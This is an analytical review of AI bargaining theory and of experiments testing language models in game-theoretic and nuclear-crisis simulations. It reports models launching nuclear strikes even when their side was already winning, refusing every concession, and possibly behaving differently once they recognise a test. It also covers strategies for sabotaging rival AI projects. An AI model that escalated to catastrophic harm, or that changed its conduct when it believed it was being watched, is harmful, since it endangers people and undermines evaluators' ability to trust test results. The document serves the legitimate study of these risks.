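Some proposals would reduce the damage from a clash without making an agent concede more. One is to give the agent a *surrogate goal*. Its developers would make it treat threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds (Clifton's example), as seriously as threats against what its owners really value. A blackmailer who would have threatened to wreck a hospital could threaten to simulate clouds instead. The agent would give in exactly as often as before, but if it refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt.

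The agent must care about the two threats almost equally. If it cared less about the simulated clouds, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the hospital, and if it cared more, it would attract extra threats. The blackmailer must also believe that the concern is real. A surrogate goal can only redirect harm that someone threatens to get something else, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who simply wants the victim gone.

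Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a related idea, *safe Pareto improvements*. People who let AI agents negotiate for them agree to change the agents' instructions so that, however the negotiation goes, each person does at least as well as under the old instructions. In the example of 100 points, they could replace the fight with a milder outcome that leaves each side with 20. If the agents would have fought a quarter of the time, each side gains 5 points on average without conceding anything in the negotiation itself.

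This works only if the agents keep bargaining as if a clash would still leave them with nothing. If they took the milder outcome into account, demanding 60 would become worthwhile once the chance that the other demands 40 reached 50 percent instead of 67 percent, and they would clash more often. Clifton notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on a strong ability to make commitments and reveal information.

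A substitute for fighting also works only if the losing side accepts the result. Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site instead of going to war over it. Unless they have bound themselves to the result beforehand, the country that loses the draw can still go to war. Such a substitute is therefore least reliable when the loser expects the result to be permanent.

### Sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance

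States may also fear that a rival will use AI to gain a permanent advantage over them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

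The threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that sabotages a dangerous project in time protects itself. The penalty is also much milder than mutual ruin, because the target survives and can resume normal competition.

But to deter a state, a mild penalty has to be much more certain than a severe one. Suppose a state gets 3 points a round from ordinary competition, 10 if it achieves dominance and 2 if sabotage stops its project. A very patient state has reason to pursue dominance unless the chance of being stopped is above 87.5 percent. In the earlier nuclear example, a 25 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter.

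*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on each side being able to see the other's projects well enough and sabotage them. If a rival notices 90 percent of projects and stops 90 percent of those it notices, it stops only 81 percent overall. A state can also try again. Even if sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

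States can make sabotage harder by protecting their data centres and computer networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic attacks and would be dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to risk a war to stop the project, and the rival might attack before the protection was complete.

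Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them. Openness would reduce the risk of an attack on a harmless project, but it would also show a rival where to attack.

A state may also decide not to carry out the sabotage when the time comes. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

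## How do language models behave when the future is short or one move can be final?

Most of the arguments about AI agents so far are theoretical, but researchers can also test existing language models (AI systems that write text) by describing a game and asking for the next move. Several researchers have done this since 2025, usually by reducing the number of future rounds players can expect. Only a few have let a single move end the game or destroy a player.

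### When play may stop at any moment

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. In the main tournaments, two copies of an OpenAI model and two of a Google model played against each other and against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each model's prompt included the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

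| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Both grim trigger and tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at the two higher values of δ, the chance of another round, but neither can at 0.25. At that value, even against grim trigger, a player expects 5.33 points from defecting and only 4 from cooperating. Gemini adjusted to this, but GPT-4o mini did not. In a sample of explanations from the shortest matches, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned the chance that the match would end, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of those 3 cited the 75 percent chance of ending, but GPT-4o mini still cooperated, on the grounds that this might build trust if the game went on.

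Each tournament had five phases, and the strategies that scored best gained copies while the others lost them. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini and tit-for-tat had both disappeared by the third phase. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting took the other 8. GPT-4o mini usually retaliated when a partner betrayed it, but three-quarters of matches ended before it could. When the chance of a match ending was 10 percent, GPT-4o mini gained a place and Gemini did not.

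Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in a separate tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, so its response to a shorter future was not tested. It cooperated 96 percent of the time. After a betrayal, it went back to cooperating 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. It still finished with more copies than GPT-4o mini, though fewer than Gemini.

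Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Strategies disappeared between phases because of their scores over many matches, and no single move could eliminate a strategy. The tournaments therefore test how models behave when the future is short, but not how they behave when a loss is irreversible.

### When both sides can crash

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on single high-stakes decisions. They wrote 1,535 scenarios (2,009 in an earlier version) based on a catalogue of AI risks and fitted each to one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself, and a game counted as a success only if the two choices produced the best joint result.

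The models succeeded in 61 percent of games. Both copies cooperated in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 77 percent of games of *chicken*. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash.

Cobben and colleagues suggest that the catastrophic result of a crash deterred the models. But chicken and the prisoner's dilemma also differ in which move is best for a selfish player. In chicken, it should swerve if it expects the other player to go straight, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should defect whatever it expects the other to do. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two games how much the prospect of ruin itself affected the models' choices.

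For six of the models, Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the overall success rate by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding agreements also helped overall, but in the game of chicken they increased crashes from 6 percent of games to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with agreements. When models learned that the other side would swerve, they often went straight. Clifton's two bargaining agents fail in the same way when each counts on the other to accept the smaller share.

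### When an attack ends the game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, made retaliation impossible. In each round, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini, and each version of the game had 80 runs.

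| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two agents, unknown length, with messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |

When the agents knew which round was the last, every game ended in an attack, as backward induction predicts. Backward induction also predicts an attack in the first round, but on average the peace lasted a little longer. In their private reasoning, many agents worked backwards from the last round. When they didn't know how long the game would last, some argued for striking first as a precaution and others for trying to keep the peace.

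Three agents fought more often than two, and Chupilkin links this to a greater fear of attack. But a third agent also adds another potential attacker. If each agent attacked independently and as often as before, the share of games with an attack would still rise from 65 percent with two agents to about 79 percent with three.

The effect of messages is also hard to interpret. Agents could not read each other's messages until the next round, and nearly all the attacks came in the first round, so the drop from 65 to 42.5 percent must come mostly from agents that held back before they had read any messages. Perhaps being able to send a message was enough to make them expect cooperation.

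Chupilkin told the agents how the outcomes ranked but gave no numbers, so they could not work out whether a long peace was worth more than one successful attack. An attack was final because it ended the game, whether or not it would have destroyed the victim.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tests a case closer to one-sided elimination. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches them, it wins at once by eliminating Beta, which can't retaliate. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising tension, then asked each model, as Alpha's adviser, for a single decision in the tenth and last round. The table shows how often the models launched in 30 runs of each scenario in English.

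| | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

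The last column is the most informative because Alpha would have won anyway. Six of the nine models still destroyed Beta more than half the time. In one such run, Claude Sonnet reasoned that a launch "eliminates all uncertainty" at no risk. Sonnet launched in 11 of the 17 runs where its reasoning contained no moral language and in 1 of the 13 where it contained some. Touchent cautions that this difference doesn't prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

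The instructions favoured launching. They stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and they did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent also described the task as an academic game, because some models refuse to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Under the rules, nuclear war meant mutual destruction only if both sides launched a full attack in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could hope to win.

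In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher on Payne's scale. That figure includes threats against cities, which rank above a limited strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

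The models often gave reputation as their reason for not backing down. In one game, Claude argued that a retreat would show every rival that pressure worked. In another, it recognised that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated.

Payne's scenarios gave the models some of these reasons. One included a warning that allies would defect if the player looked weak. Another included a report that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and a statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Because of these prompts and a rule that gives territory to the more aggressive side, the lack of concessions is weak evidence of how the models would behave in general.

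*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that this kind of experiment has produced. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, gives its own title as an example of an accurate headline that should make readers suspicious. Full nuclear attacks occurred three times, and Gemini chose one of them. The other two happened because Payne's software replaced 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones to imitate accidents. Payne chose those percentages, so the results do not show how likely a real accident is.

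Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It lost all four of its open-ended games against them but won six of eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes near the end, which the accident rule turned into a full nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats. As in the earlier model of rare dangerous rounds, past restraint was poor evidence of what a player would do when everything was at stake.

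Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the player's survival. GPT-5.2's behaviour may therefore have changed partly because of those threats.

### How much can such games prove?

Touchent's models faced a last round and a fatal move at the same time, and Payne's often did too, so neither experiment can separate the effect of a short future from that of an irreversible loss. A cleaner test, which none of these studies includes, would keep the chance of another round at 90 percent and vary only the chance that a betrayal eliminates the partner. Researchers could then compare the results with the earlier model of elimination.

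Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, doubts that toy games with current models can show how advanced agents will behave in real situations. One reason is that the classic games probably appear in the models' training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memorised answers help little against unfamiliar opponents in matches of random length. But a model could play as Gemini did in the shortest matches just by remembering that defecting scores better when a game is nearly over.

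Tilli also argues that the framing of a game can affect the results, and the other experiments support this. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories of prisoner's dilemmas and chicken, the success rate fell by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas.

Claude Sonnet's decision to launch also depended on language. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English therefore more than doubled the original rate of 40 percent. Five of the nine models showed no such language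 effect and launched in most runs.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behavior in any one was a poor guide to its behavior in the others. In the earlier version of GT-HarmBench, it and its copy cooperated in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 91 percent of games of chicken. It was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended crises, but it launched in every one of Touchent's English runs.

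Tilli is also concerned that current models are not very good at pursuing goals. A model may cooperate because it fails to see how it could gain by defecting, and a more capable successor might see it. This could explain why GPT-4o mini cooperated in the shortest matches, since the researchers had asked it to maximise its own score.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, but it is hard to say which way this would bias the results. A model might show more restraint, or it might launch missiles more readily because nobody would really die. Touchent met refusals when asking directly, which suggests that describing the decision as a game makes some models more willing to launch.

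Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of an agent across many tasks, such as how much it discounts the future and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could then use whole games to check whether those properties predict how the games turn out. Tests of nuclear decisions are also becoming broader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

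OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than those tested in these experiments, and a new version can behave quite differently. When the chance of the game ending was 25 percent, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 47 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77 percent.
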